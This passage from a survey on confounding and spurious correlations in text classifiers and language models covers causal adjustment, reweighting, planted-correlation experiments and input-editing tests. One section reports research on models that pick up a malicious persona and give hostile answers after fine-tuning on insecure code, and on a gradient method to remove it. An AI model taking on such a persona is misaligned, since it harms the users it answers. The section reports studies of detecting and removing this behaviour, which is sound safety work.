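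One method turns each embedding into 128 sparse features and adjusts for a small subset of them. It first uses a regression that penalises large coefficients to pick features that predict the treatment. It adds more for as long as a statistical test on held-out texts finds that the remaining features would improve the prediction. It then matches treated and untreated texts whose selected features fall into the same bins, and drops texts without a match. The alternative is double machine learning, which combines an outcome model with a propensity model.

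The tests used real documents with simulated treatments and outcomes, and the true effect was 2. In one test, the hidden confounder was whether a newsgroup post was about computers. In another, it was a set of five subject labels for European Union laws, and a law could have more than one label.

| Adjustment | Posts: bias | Posts: treated texts kept | Laws: bias | Laws: treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
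| None | 0.153 | all | 0.286 | all |
| Full embedding, double machine learning | 0.187 | all | 0.291 | all |
| Topic model, matching | 0.115 | 2.2% | 0.034 | 20.9% |
| All sparse features, matching | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.034 | 0.3% |
| Selected sparse features, matching | 0.031 | 15.3% | 0.031 | 0.4% |

Adjusting with the full embedding was slightly worse than not adjusting. Selection kept far more of the newsgroup posts than matching on all the features, but the share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from 91% to 65%. On the laws, selection hardly helped, and an older topic model did about as well on bias while keeping 50 times as many texts. An estimate based on 0.4% of the treated texts may not describe the rest. This matters little in a simulation where the effect is the same for every text, but it could matter a great deal in practice.

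People can read the features this approach selects, which helps them check for errors. When religion was one of the confounders, the selected features included references to Bible verses, and an analyst who found no such feature would know that something had gone wrong. The method does not carry over directly to politeness, because a procedure that selects whatever best predicts the treatment would start with the features that encode politeness itself.

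### Back-door adjustment for a classifier

Correcting a classifier is in some ways easier than estimating the size of an effect, because the classifier only has to predict accurately under changed conditions. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, consider a confounder that is known for the training texts but not for new ones. In their example, a classifier predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. If 90% of the women in the training data smoke and 50% of the men do, the classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. It will then do badly on a population in which 10% of the women smoke.

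An ordinary classifier in effect computes

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

where x is the text and z the confounder. The factor P(z | x) is a guess at the person's gender from their words. Landeiro and Culotta replace it with P(z), the share of each gender in the training data:

Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

One correction is to train a logistic regression with gender as an extra input, run it on each new text once for each gender, and average the two probabilities, weighted by each gender's share of the data. Suppose the model gives a probability of smoking of 0.8 if the writer is a woman and 0.2 if the writer is a man. If the data has equal numbers of women and men, the output is 0.5, even when the vocabulary suggests that the writer is a woman.

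One extra input can compete with thousands of words because training penalises large coefficients. Once gender is available directly, training tends to give less weight to words that merely indicate it. Landeiro and Culotta strengthened the effect by giving the gender input a value of 10 instead of 1, so that a smaller coefficient, which is penalised less, contributes as much to the prediction.

They tested this by predicting whether 6,000 Twitter users were from New York or Los Angeles, with gender, inferred from first names, as the confounder. They varied the correlation between city and gender from training set to test set but kept the overall shares of each city and gender the same. When the correlation changed by 0.6 or more, the adjusted classifier was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one. When it didn't change, the adjusted classifier was about 2 points less accurate.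 The coefficients of "makeup" and "bestie" moved close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

Discarding users until city and gender were independent worked about as well as the other methods on Twitter. It did about ten points worse on film reviews with horror as the confounder, because so few reviews were of horror films that it meant discarding most of the data.

The adjustment also helped when the correlation changed naturally over time, though the gains were smaller. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, with healthcare as a confounding topic. The ordinary classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.785 with no shift in the correlation between party and topic to 0.64 with a shift of 0.4. At that shift, the adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher than the ordinary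 one.

A test on speeches in the Canadian parliament shows where the method stops working. The task was to tell Liberals from Conservatives, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one, so the earlier speeches alone can't show whether a difference in language comes from party or from being in government. When only five members of the later parliament were added to the training data, discarding data until it was balanced beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment became the best method once about 58 members were added.

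### Which kind of independence to require

One can penalise a classifier during training whenever its outputs are related to the confounder, instead of averaging over the confounder. Veitch and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on whether the label or the text came first. They start from a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to a property Z, and ask what its outputs must look like in ordinary data, which lacks the counterfactual texts.

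| How the data arose | What invariance implies for the output |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |
| The text causes the label, which shares a cause with Z | Independent of Z |
| The text causes the label, the link with Z comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |

MNLI's annotators were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. If 60% of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, a perfect classifier would answer "contradiction" twice as often when there was a negation. Requiring its outputs to be independent of negation would therefore penalize correct answers. But among the contradictions, a classifier should not do better on those with a negation.

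Helpfulness votes are a label that comes after the text. In the earlier example, they are related to a review's sentiment because both depend on whether the product is a book. An invariant predictor uses only the parts of a review that its sentiment doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues assume that these parts are unrelated to sentiment, so the predictor's output should also be unrelated to it. But among reviews with the same number of votes, the positive ones probably got some of their votes because they are about books, and are a little less useful than the others. A good predictor's output would reflect this difference, and the MNLI penalty would penalize it for doing so.

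Veitch and colleagues turn the conditions into a training method by adding a term to the usual loss. The term measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between texts with Z = 0 and texts with Z = 1, either across all texts or separately for each label.

Even a classifier with a penalty of zero may rely on Z, for two reasons. First, scores can be independent of Z across a group of texts even when changing Z changes each text's score, which violates invariance. If a name raised the score of every comedy from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered that of every drama from 0.9 to 0.1, then with equal numbers of both, the distribution of scores would be the same with and without the name. Second, confounding can hide an effect, as it did for the actor's name in the earlier example. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap between independence and invariance as a basic limit of observational data. The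 conditions can therefore rule out invariance but can't establish it.

They tested how much this matters by training BERT with each penalty and then editing the texts. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that it correlated with the rating. When they switched the suffix, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of reviews under the penalty suited to these data. Under the other penalty it changed in 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced accuracy.

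They also used real sentiment as the unwanted property, with star ratings as a stand-in. They predicted either helpfulness votes or whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is a cause of the text. They controlled the correlation with sentiment by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, or by choosing which reviews to include. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation in the test data moved away from that in training, and on helpfulness it fell below chance. The matching penalty made accuracy much steadier but slightly lower on data like the training set. When the model predicted the clothing tag, the wrong penalty made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

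On MNLI, the penalty computed within labels greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the other penalty did not improve it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few properties. The researchers could record all of them and could edit all but negation mechanically.

### Reweighting the training examples

Reweighting leaves the training objective alone and changes how much each example counts. To break the link between a label y and an unwanted property v, each example gets the weight

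w = P(v) · P(y) / P(v, y)

In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews with α = 0.6, for instance, 40% of reviews praise pizza and 10% criticise it. If sentiment were independent of the food, both shares would be 25%, so the weights are 0.625 and 2.5.

When the property has many values or is continuous, counting combinations becomes impractical. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting instead. The method shuffles the unwanted properties among the examples, which destroys their relation to the label, and trains a classifier to tell real pairings from shuffled ones. Pairings that look shuffled get high weights. The paper's models first predict human-readable concepts and then predict the label from them, so a user can mark a concept as unwanted, remove it and retrain on the weighted data. In one example, where backgrounds are spurious, a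 picture of a waterbird on a beach gets a low weight and one of a waterbird on grass gets a high weight. The concept values are approximations, so any mistakes in them carry over to the weights.

Weighting reduces precision. In the restaurant example, 1,000 weighted reviews give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. If only 1% of reviews went against the correlation, the 1,000 would be equivalent to about 40. This loss matters less for some tasks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that a new method reached 95.1% accuracy on the worst group when 1% of training examples went against the correlation, compared with 98.4% when 20% did. But the task was to recognise digits whose colour was misleading, and a digit's shape is much simpler than the meaning of a review.

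Results on text show a harder trade-off. Bansal and Sharma took film reviews that mention a numerical rating and replaced ratings of 7, 8 or 9 with a marker. They compared balanced subsampling, a crude form of reweighting, with their own method, which adds copies of reviews with the marker switched. The larger the marker's estimated effect, the more often their method changes the copies' labels.

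| Training method | Negative reviews with the marker | Positive reviews without it | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 20.8% | 89.0% |
| Marker deleted | 79.4% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Balanced subsampling | 65.1% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Switched copies, estimated effect | 15.3% | 43.3% | 89.4% |
| Switched copies, effect set to zero | 33.3% | 46.8% | 89.3% |

Bansal and Sharma argue for enforcing the estimated effect, because a high rating is real evidence of a good opinion. On these reviews, however, setting the effect to zero did better on both difficult groups and barely reduced overall accuracy. On their two sets of online comments, enforcing the estimate gave higher overall accuracy, but by less than one point.

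### Errors in the record of the confounder

All of these corrections need someone to choose the confounder, and most need its value for every training text. In Ding and colleagues' clinical corpus, the source of each passage is beyond doubt because hospitals have records of which notes they wrote. The value is less certain when gender is guessed from a first name or sentiment from a star rating.

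Even small errors in recording a confounder can leave much of the false effect in place. In the earlier Spielberg example, the sentiment model ignored his name, and adjusting for praise removed the whole false effect of 0.32. Suppose instead that one review in ten has the wrong entry for praise. Among reviews recorded as containing praise, 97% of those naming Spielberg actually contain it, compared with 86% of the rest. Among those recorded as containing none, the figures are 31% and 7%. Praise adds 0.8 to the model's output, so these differences produce gaps of 0.09 and 0.19. If few reviews name him, the average weighted by group size is 0.15, nearly half of the original false effect.

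Landeiro and Culotta saw the same thing when they added errors to the gender labels of their Twitter users. With correct labels, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82, but most of that gain disappeared as the errors increased. Keith and colleagues list such errors as an open problem when a classifier infers confounders from text. Many researchers adjust for a summary of all the text they have instead of naming confounders, but then they must assume that the summary captures every confounder.

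Adjusting for extra variables just in case can also make results worse. In a test on Yelp reviews, Landeiro and Culotta found that adjusting for the type of business improved on the ordinary classifier by up to 20%, while adjusting for the reviewer's gender made it slightly worse. Men and women wrote such similar reviews that there was little influence of gender to remove, and the extra input gave the model something new to overfit. A more serious danger is that a text may record common effects of the treatment and the outcome as well as their common causes. Adjusting for a common effect creates a correlation between the two, as with the burglary and the earthquake, and Keith and colleagues leave open whether one can use a text to adjust for the causes alone.

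## Training models on data with a known or planted correlation

Statistical corrections are hard to check on natural data because nobody knows the true effect. A researcher who plants a correlation knows how it arose and can observe what a model learns from it. Joshi and colleagues, for example, planted one by adding "!!" to MNLI hypotheses.

Researchers can also plant a correlation by leaving texts out. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered real restaurant reviews, keeping only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. This left 4,038 reviews for training, and the test set consists of 4,279 counterexamples to the correlation.

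### The Monday experiment

On Academia Stack Exchange, a forum about university life, answers posted on a Monday get higher scores than answers posted on a Friday. This is probably because more people visit early in the week, since questions show the same pattern and their scores rise and fall with their view counts. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) made the weekday visible in the text by adding "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. The weekday then influenced both whether the phrase appeared and the score. The phrase could not have affected the score, because readers had voted before Loghmani added it.

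He trained a small language model with 360 million parameters in two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the forum's answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of answers to the same question to train the model to favour the one with the higher score.

| Model | Outputs with "Happy" | Outputs with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1% | 0.1% |
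| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference optimisation | 21.2% | 11.8% |

About one answer in seven was posted on a Monday, so a model that imitates the forum should produce the phrase about that often. The first increase therefore isn't due to confounding, and only the second can reflect the scores.

The correlation behind it was slight. Among the pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer had the higher score in 958 and the lower score in 887, or 52% against 48%. A rough calculation shows how preference optimisation could amplify this. The method assumes that each answer has a reward, and that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference in their rewards. On that assumption, the phrase is worth

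log(958/887) ≈ 0.077

In theory, training then multiplies the odds of producing the phrase by exp(0.077/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Loghmani's β of 0.1 gives a factor of about 2.2, which would raise "Happy" from 13.7% to about 25%. The trained model showed most of this increase.

However, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 958 to 887 about one time in ten. The result is therefore better evidence that training amplifies an imbalance in its sample than that the forum's weekday pattern caused the imbalance. "Happy" rose by 7.5 points but "Monday" by only 2.7, so much of the increase in "Happy" did not come from the planted phrase. Repeating the training with the phrase added to a random seventh of the answers would show how much preference optimisation raises the phrase's frequency when it is unrelated to the scores.

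### Headlines with and without randomisation

Loghmani also measured what a model loses when it learns from observational records. He used data from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. One training set consisted of pairs of headlines from the same test, labelled by which got more clicks. For the observational set, he kept one headline from each test with its click rate, as if the site had never run an experiment.

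He then scored both models by how likely they were to rank a more successful headline above a less successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. A 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 after training on the randomised comparisons and 0.74 after training on the observational records. The observational records are therefore useful, but the gap doesn't measure the harm from confounding alone, because the observational set had only about a quarter as many headlines and the model learned to predict click rates from it instead of comparing headlines.

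The choice of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, gives clearer evidence of confounding. Developers usually choose the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on held-out data. A penalty of 18,000 did best on held-out observational records, but 50,000 did best on the randomised pairs. Click rates changed from month to month with the site's audience and the news. The held-out records contained the same monthly swings as the training records, so a model that had learned the swings looked better than it was. At the stronger penalty, the model's predictions followed the monthly averages less closely. But a company without randomised data could not tell that 50,000 was the better choice.

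### Subtracting a known confounder

A language model trained on records of holiday rentals might learn to call a luxury property "affordable", because cheap properties get booked more often. Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, is meant to prevent this. It assumes that the outcome is a sum,

y = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

It estimates h, subtracts it from each recorded outcome, and trains the model on what is left. In the rental example, this would remove the effect of price from the booking rate before training.

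Loghmani tested the method on sports headlines with simulated outcomes. He didn't use the real forum or Upworthy outcomes because he couldn't tell whether the dates were only confounders. A change of editors at Upworthy, for instance, might have made the headlines better in some months. In the simulation, the outcome was

y = s + 0.1p + noise

where s is the headline's sentiment and p is the popularity of the topic. East Coast teams were the most popular. In the easy version, popularity had nothing to do with sentiment. In the hard version, Loghmani subtracted 10.5s from popularity, to represent sad events drawing larger audiences. Leaving out the noise, the outcome becomes

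y = s + 0.1(team − 10.5s) = −0.05s + 0.1·team

Positive headlines now do slightly worse in the records, even though sentiment has a direct effect of +1.

The table gives the average sentiment of 3,000 headlines that each model generated after training, and how many mentioned an East Coast team.

| Training signal | Easy: sentiment | Easy: East Coast | Hard: sentiment | Hard: East Coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
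| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Recorded outcome | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Outcome, with popularity as an input | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

Adding the confounder as an input, as Landeiro and Culotta did with gender, worked almost as well as DeconfoundLM in the easy version but failed in the hard one, probably because popularity and sentiment moved so closely together that the model had few examples of one changing without the other. DeconfoundLM estimated the effect of popularity with an instrumental variable, which changes the confounder but affects the outcome only through it.

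The hard version also shows that the correction depends on a causal assumption. Loghmani's formula calculates popularity from the headline's sentiment, and subtracting popularity's effect is right only if the sad event causes both the gloomy headline and the large audience. The same data would also fit the explanation that gloomy headlines themselves attract the audience, in which case popularity would be one of the ways a headline affects clicks and subtracting its effect would be a mistake. DeconfoundLM also requires a record of the confounder, assumes that the confounder's effect adds to that of the text, and has not yet been tested on real outcomes.

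A small amount of randomised data can partly correct for confounding. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes a method that trains an outcome model on a large confounded dataset and corrects it with a small randomised one, much like the corrected estimators that Bansal and Sharma compared. The method still performed well when the researchers reversed all the outcomes in the confounded data, whereas a method that used only the outcome model got much worse.

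### Which of two features a model learns

In 2026, researchers ran 1,326 contests, each between two perfectly correlated features from a list of 37, to see whether they could predict which one a model would learn. In one contest, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to give one label to code with Spanish text and another to English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on code with English text. The model labelled these by language rather than by whether they were code.

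For each test passage, they took the log-odds of the label that feature A implies over the label that feature B implies. They averaged these within each of the two new combinations, then averaged the two results to get a difference D. A positive D means that the model follows A. The researchers proposed that every feature has a single strength s, such that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4 (invented numbers), the gap of 5 would mean the model favoured language by odds of about 150 to 1.

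To test the idea, they left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the features' strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the result for the omitted pair. For fine-tuned models, the predictions explained 74% of the variance in D and were right about the winner 92.4% of the time. For probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the figures were 85% and 96.5%. The rankings for probes and fine-tuning agreed only loosely, so a feature's strength depends on the training method as well as the text.

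The strongest features included the language of a passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. When emotional tone and lying implied different labels, the fine-tuned model classified a passage by its flat tone at odds of about 270 to 1, although every sentence in it was false. Someone who trains a lie detector on lies that share a style may therefore get a model that detects the style instead. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model made the weak features stronger, especially harmfulness.

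When the instructions described the intended feature, fine-tuned models usually relied on it more, even where they had previously favoured another feature. In the larger model, this also worked for lying. Describing the feature had little effect on probes.

Another remedy is to add one of the missing combinations, such as English code with the label for code. This moved D towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 in nearly every pair. In 69% of pairs, the model also got the remaining combination right. It tended to fail when the other feature was stronger by more than about 12.7, mostly for behaviours such as lying. When the researchers added smaller numbers of counterexamples, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data.

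Giving each feature a single strength doesn't account for all the results. The model learned to classify by mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones. When the researchers reversed the pairing, so that the confident passages were sad, it learned to classify by confidence instead, which they couldn't explain. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

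AI agents carried out most of the researchers' experiments, and no one reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story was right at about 80%. They worried most about how the passages were generated. A language model wrote most of them to order, and such passages may also show each feature more plainly than ordinary writing does.

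### How many examples a task needs

Confounding can also distort estimates of how much training data a task requires. Suppose someone trains models on many collections of text and finds that those trained on more Python programs write better Python. Collections with more Python probably also contain more code in other languages, which may also improve the models' Python.

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with artificial languages, where they could count everything exactly. A probabilistic automaton generates each language by moving between a fixed set of states and emitting a symbol at each step, with set probabilities. A "task" is something like learning what comes after a particular state, and the researchers measured how far a trained model's predictions were from the true probabilities there.

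Let a be the automaton, N the number of times the target occurs in the training data, and M the model's error. Comparing collections that happen to contain n occurrences gives

E[M | N = n] = Σ_a E[M | a, N = n] · P(a | N = n)

Setting the count from outside gives

E[M | do(N = n)] = Σ_a E[M | a, N = n] · P(a)

This is the adjustment formula, with the automaton treated as the confounder because automata that tend to produce n occurrences may also be unusually easy or hard to learn.

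To estimate the second quantity, the researchers had to generate data with exactly n occurrences of the target from automata that would rarely produce that many. Generating collections at random and discarding those with the wrong count would take far too long, so they replaced each probability in the automaton with a list whose entries correspond to zero occurrences, one, two, and so on. To combine two steps, they added the probabilities of all the ways to reach each total. For example, if each step produces the target with probability 0.3, the list for one step is (0.7, 0.3) and the list for two steps is (0.49, 0.42, 0.09). The finished lists give the probability of each count from any state onwards. The sampler uses them to divide the n occurrences among the strings, then to choose each symbol according to how many occurrences are still needed.

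In the largest experiment, the researchers drew 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When they controlled the count of a symbol, a model's error on it fell as the count rose. When they compared the collections without controlling the count, the error first rose with the count, peaked at around 250 occurrences and then fell. The initial rise appeared because the automata that produced few occurrences were easier to learn, not because a little extra data makes a model worse.

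The gap remained when one automaton's structure stayed fixed and only its probabilities varied. At a few states, the gap approached or exceeded a factor of ten when the target was rare. But its size and shape differed from state to state, so no single correction would have fixed the naive estimates.

Controlling the count removes its link to the choice of automaton, but it doesn't hold everything else constant. Data with more visits to a state may also contain longer strings, in which case the estimated effect includes the effect of length. The method would be harder to apply to natural language, because someone would have to decide what counts as an example of a task and label the examples, at least approximately. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also used only one size of each kind of network, so their curves are better read as a warning about method than as estimates for larger models.

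### From planted to natural correlations

Planted correlations show what a model can learn, but they are usually stronger and simpler than natural ones. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries always had one sequence, and facts about genres had another.

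The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. When the researchers replaced words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, even though the change should have altered the meaning. When they used random words of the right parts of speech instead, it gave the original answer only 13% of the time. The model therefore depended on the pattern but also used the words to some extent.

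The researchers then looked for the same weakness in models they had not trained, using tasks from a public collection of instructions. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 85% with reworded versions of the task's usual templates and 48% with templates from other tasks. The drop resembles the one in the experiment with the planted correlation, but it has more possible explanations. A template written for another task may be a worse instruction for this one, and the researchers could not know exactly which combinations of template and task the model had seen in training.

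When the training data are public, researchers can also change them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all the data they used to turn it into an assistant. The model sometimes answered questions containing formal words in code, even when nobody had asked for code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

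Tülu 3 also denied true statements about inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not. About 250 of its training examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, and with added examples in which the premise was true. Removing false-premise examples or adding true-premise ones made the model deny fewer true facts, and it still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

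This is stronger evidence than a match between a dataset and a model's errors, because the researchers changed the data and the behaviour changed with it. But the experiment covered only supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned there. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a similar fault. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered "no" and then gave 13 as the correct sum. Its training data aren't public, so outsiders can't run the same check.

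*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 10,000 Tülu 3 training examples, mathematical questions were correlated with answers containing "I hope it is correct". Further tests are needed to determine whether the trained model learned to add the phrase and, if so, whether the mathematics or some formatting triggers it.

### Removing a correlation during fine-tuning

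Retraining on balanced data requires someone to have noticed the problem. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labels for the unwanted feature. Its main example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. The people who made the training data had asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this choice is a confounder that put both the insecure code and a malicious persona into every example. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same kind of code did not have this effect when it was presented as teaching material.

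GRASP starts with ordinary fine-tuning and examines the change in each of the model's weight matrices, ΔW. It assumes that learning the persona pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, while learning the task pushes them in many directions, because insecure code involves many kinds of vulnerability. The persona should then be the largest single component of ΔW. A standard decomposition expresses that component as two unit vectors, v for what the model reads from its input and u for what it writes to its output.

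The researchers then discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original one. At every step they remove that component from the gradient g, the change that training would otherwise make:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of g lies along uvᵀ. The trained model keeps, and can still use, whatever the original model represented in that direction, but training can add little to it.

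Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the component found and the true persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

1 − 2m/(a√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here m is the size of the task's average push, a is the size of the persona's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the persona's push is five times as large and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. If the two are equally large and the task has one direction, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing.

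They tested the method on three datasets. For the first two, they measured the unwanted behaviour as the share of misaligned answers to general questions, not counting incoherent ones. For the third, they measured it as the probability of a right-leaning answer on political topics.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour: ordinary | Unwanted behaviour: GRASP | Task score: ordinary | Task score: GRASP |
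|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice from Reddit | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The third dataset is the closest to a natural correlation, since people wrote the posts for their own reasons, but the researchers strengthened the correlation by selecting 70% right-leaning posts and 30% neutral ones. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. It also preserved more of the model's ability to give financial advice than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the original model scored 1.69 on that measure, better than either fine-tuned model.

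GRASP alone also can't establish that a direction is spurious, because it finds whatever dominates the change in the weights, which could be the task itself if the task is narrow. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where their assumptions seemed plausible, and recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. A weak correlation like the 52-to-48 split in the Monday experiment would probably not dominate the change in the weights, so GRASP could miss it even though it was enough to change what the model wrote.

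## Editing the input to test what a model uses

The most direct way to find out what a trained model uses is to change one property of a text, keep the rest the same, and compare the outputs. This requires no retraining and no access to the model's weights or training data.

### Invariance and sensitivity tests

In an invariance test, the edit should not affect the correct answer, so the model's output should stay the same. In a sensitivity test, the edit changes the correct answer, so the output should change too. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" is an invariance test, and replacing "was" with "wasn't" is a sensitivity test.

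Neither invariance tests nor sensitivity tests are enough on their own. A model that calls every review positive passes every invariance test, and one that answers "negative" whenever a sentence contains "wasn't" passes the sensitivity test above but gets "The pizza wasn't disappointing" wrong.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) in effect created a large sensitivity test by paying crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other original reviews but 51.0% on their revised versions, no better than guessing. BERT's score fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. The linear classifier must have relied heavily on words that the crowdworkers left alone, but the score doesn't identify those words. An invariance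 test is more specific, because a change in the output points to whatever was edited.

Edited pairs also show the size of an effect. If x is a text, x′ is its edited version and f is the model's output, the individual effect of the edit is f(x′) − f(x). Averaging over n pairs edited in the same direction estimates the causal concept effect:

(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

An average near zero does not prove that a model ignores the concept, because opposite effects on different texts can cancel out.

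### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava combined invariance tests with an automatic search for patterns to test. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without labels, and asked it for recurring superficial patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o also wrote a line of code to detect it in a pair, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code, and GPT-4o rewrote it where necessary. Dropping duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 suggestions to 172.

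The researchers then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in one part of the data, correcting for the large number of tests, and repeated the test on a held-out 30%. To pass, a pattern had to raise the odds of the label by at least half both times. They merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

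GPT-4o then edited pairs that contained a pattern. After each edit, the code had to return false and the correct label had to be the same as before. Qwen3-32B judged the label without access to the intended answer, and GPT-4o tried again if the edit failed. For each successful edit, the researchers calculated

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where the label is the one that the pattern predicts. They counted a pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test was significant at the 0.01 level. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

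| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio in the data | Average change for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
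| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same conclusions in all three training runs. According to the test, neither model used the pattern with the strongest correlation in the data. But that pattern had only 27 usable edits, compared with 421 for negation words, and its average effect on BERT was nearly as large as theirs. The researchers calculated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

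A bigger concern is that some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found five that arguably did, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the label, the probability that even a perfect classifier gives the original label would fall by about 10 points on average, as much as many of the measured effects. Label changes are less likely to explain the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa, the more accurate model, processed the same edited pairs and its output hardly changed.

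Many edits also removed several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each average as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. In an example about temples in Nepal, one rewrite removed four patterns, including negation. The rewritten hypothesis still contains a negation (temples "cannot" use the pagoda form), but the code's list of negation words doesn't include "cannot". The test therefore measures reliance on particular words more than reliance on negation.

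In a sentiment task, the same procedure found no sign that the model used any of the patterns, though the researchers tried only BERT and trained it once. The patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", which raised the odds of a label about fivefold on average. Five patterns had enough examples to test in one set of film reviews, and eight did in another. Removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment itself. BERT may still use these words. A negative review edited to remove "terrible" had to express disapproval in some other way, so a model that relied on disapproving words in general would give much the same output.

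### Retraining on the verified patterns

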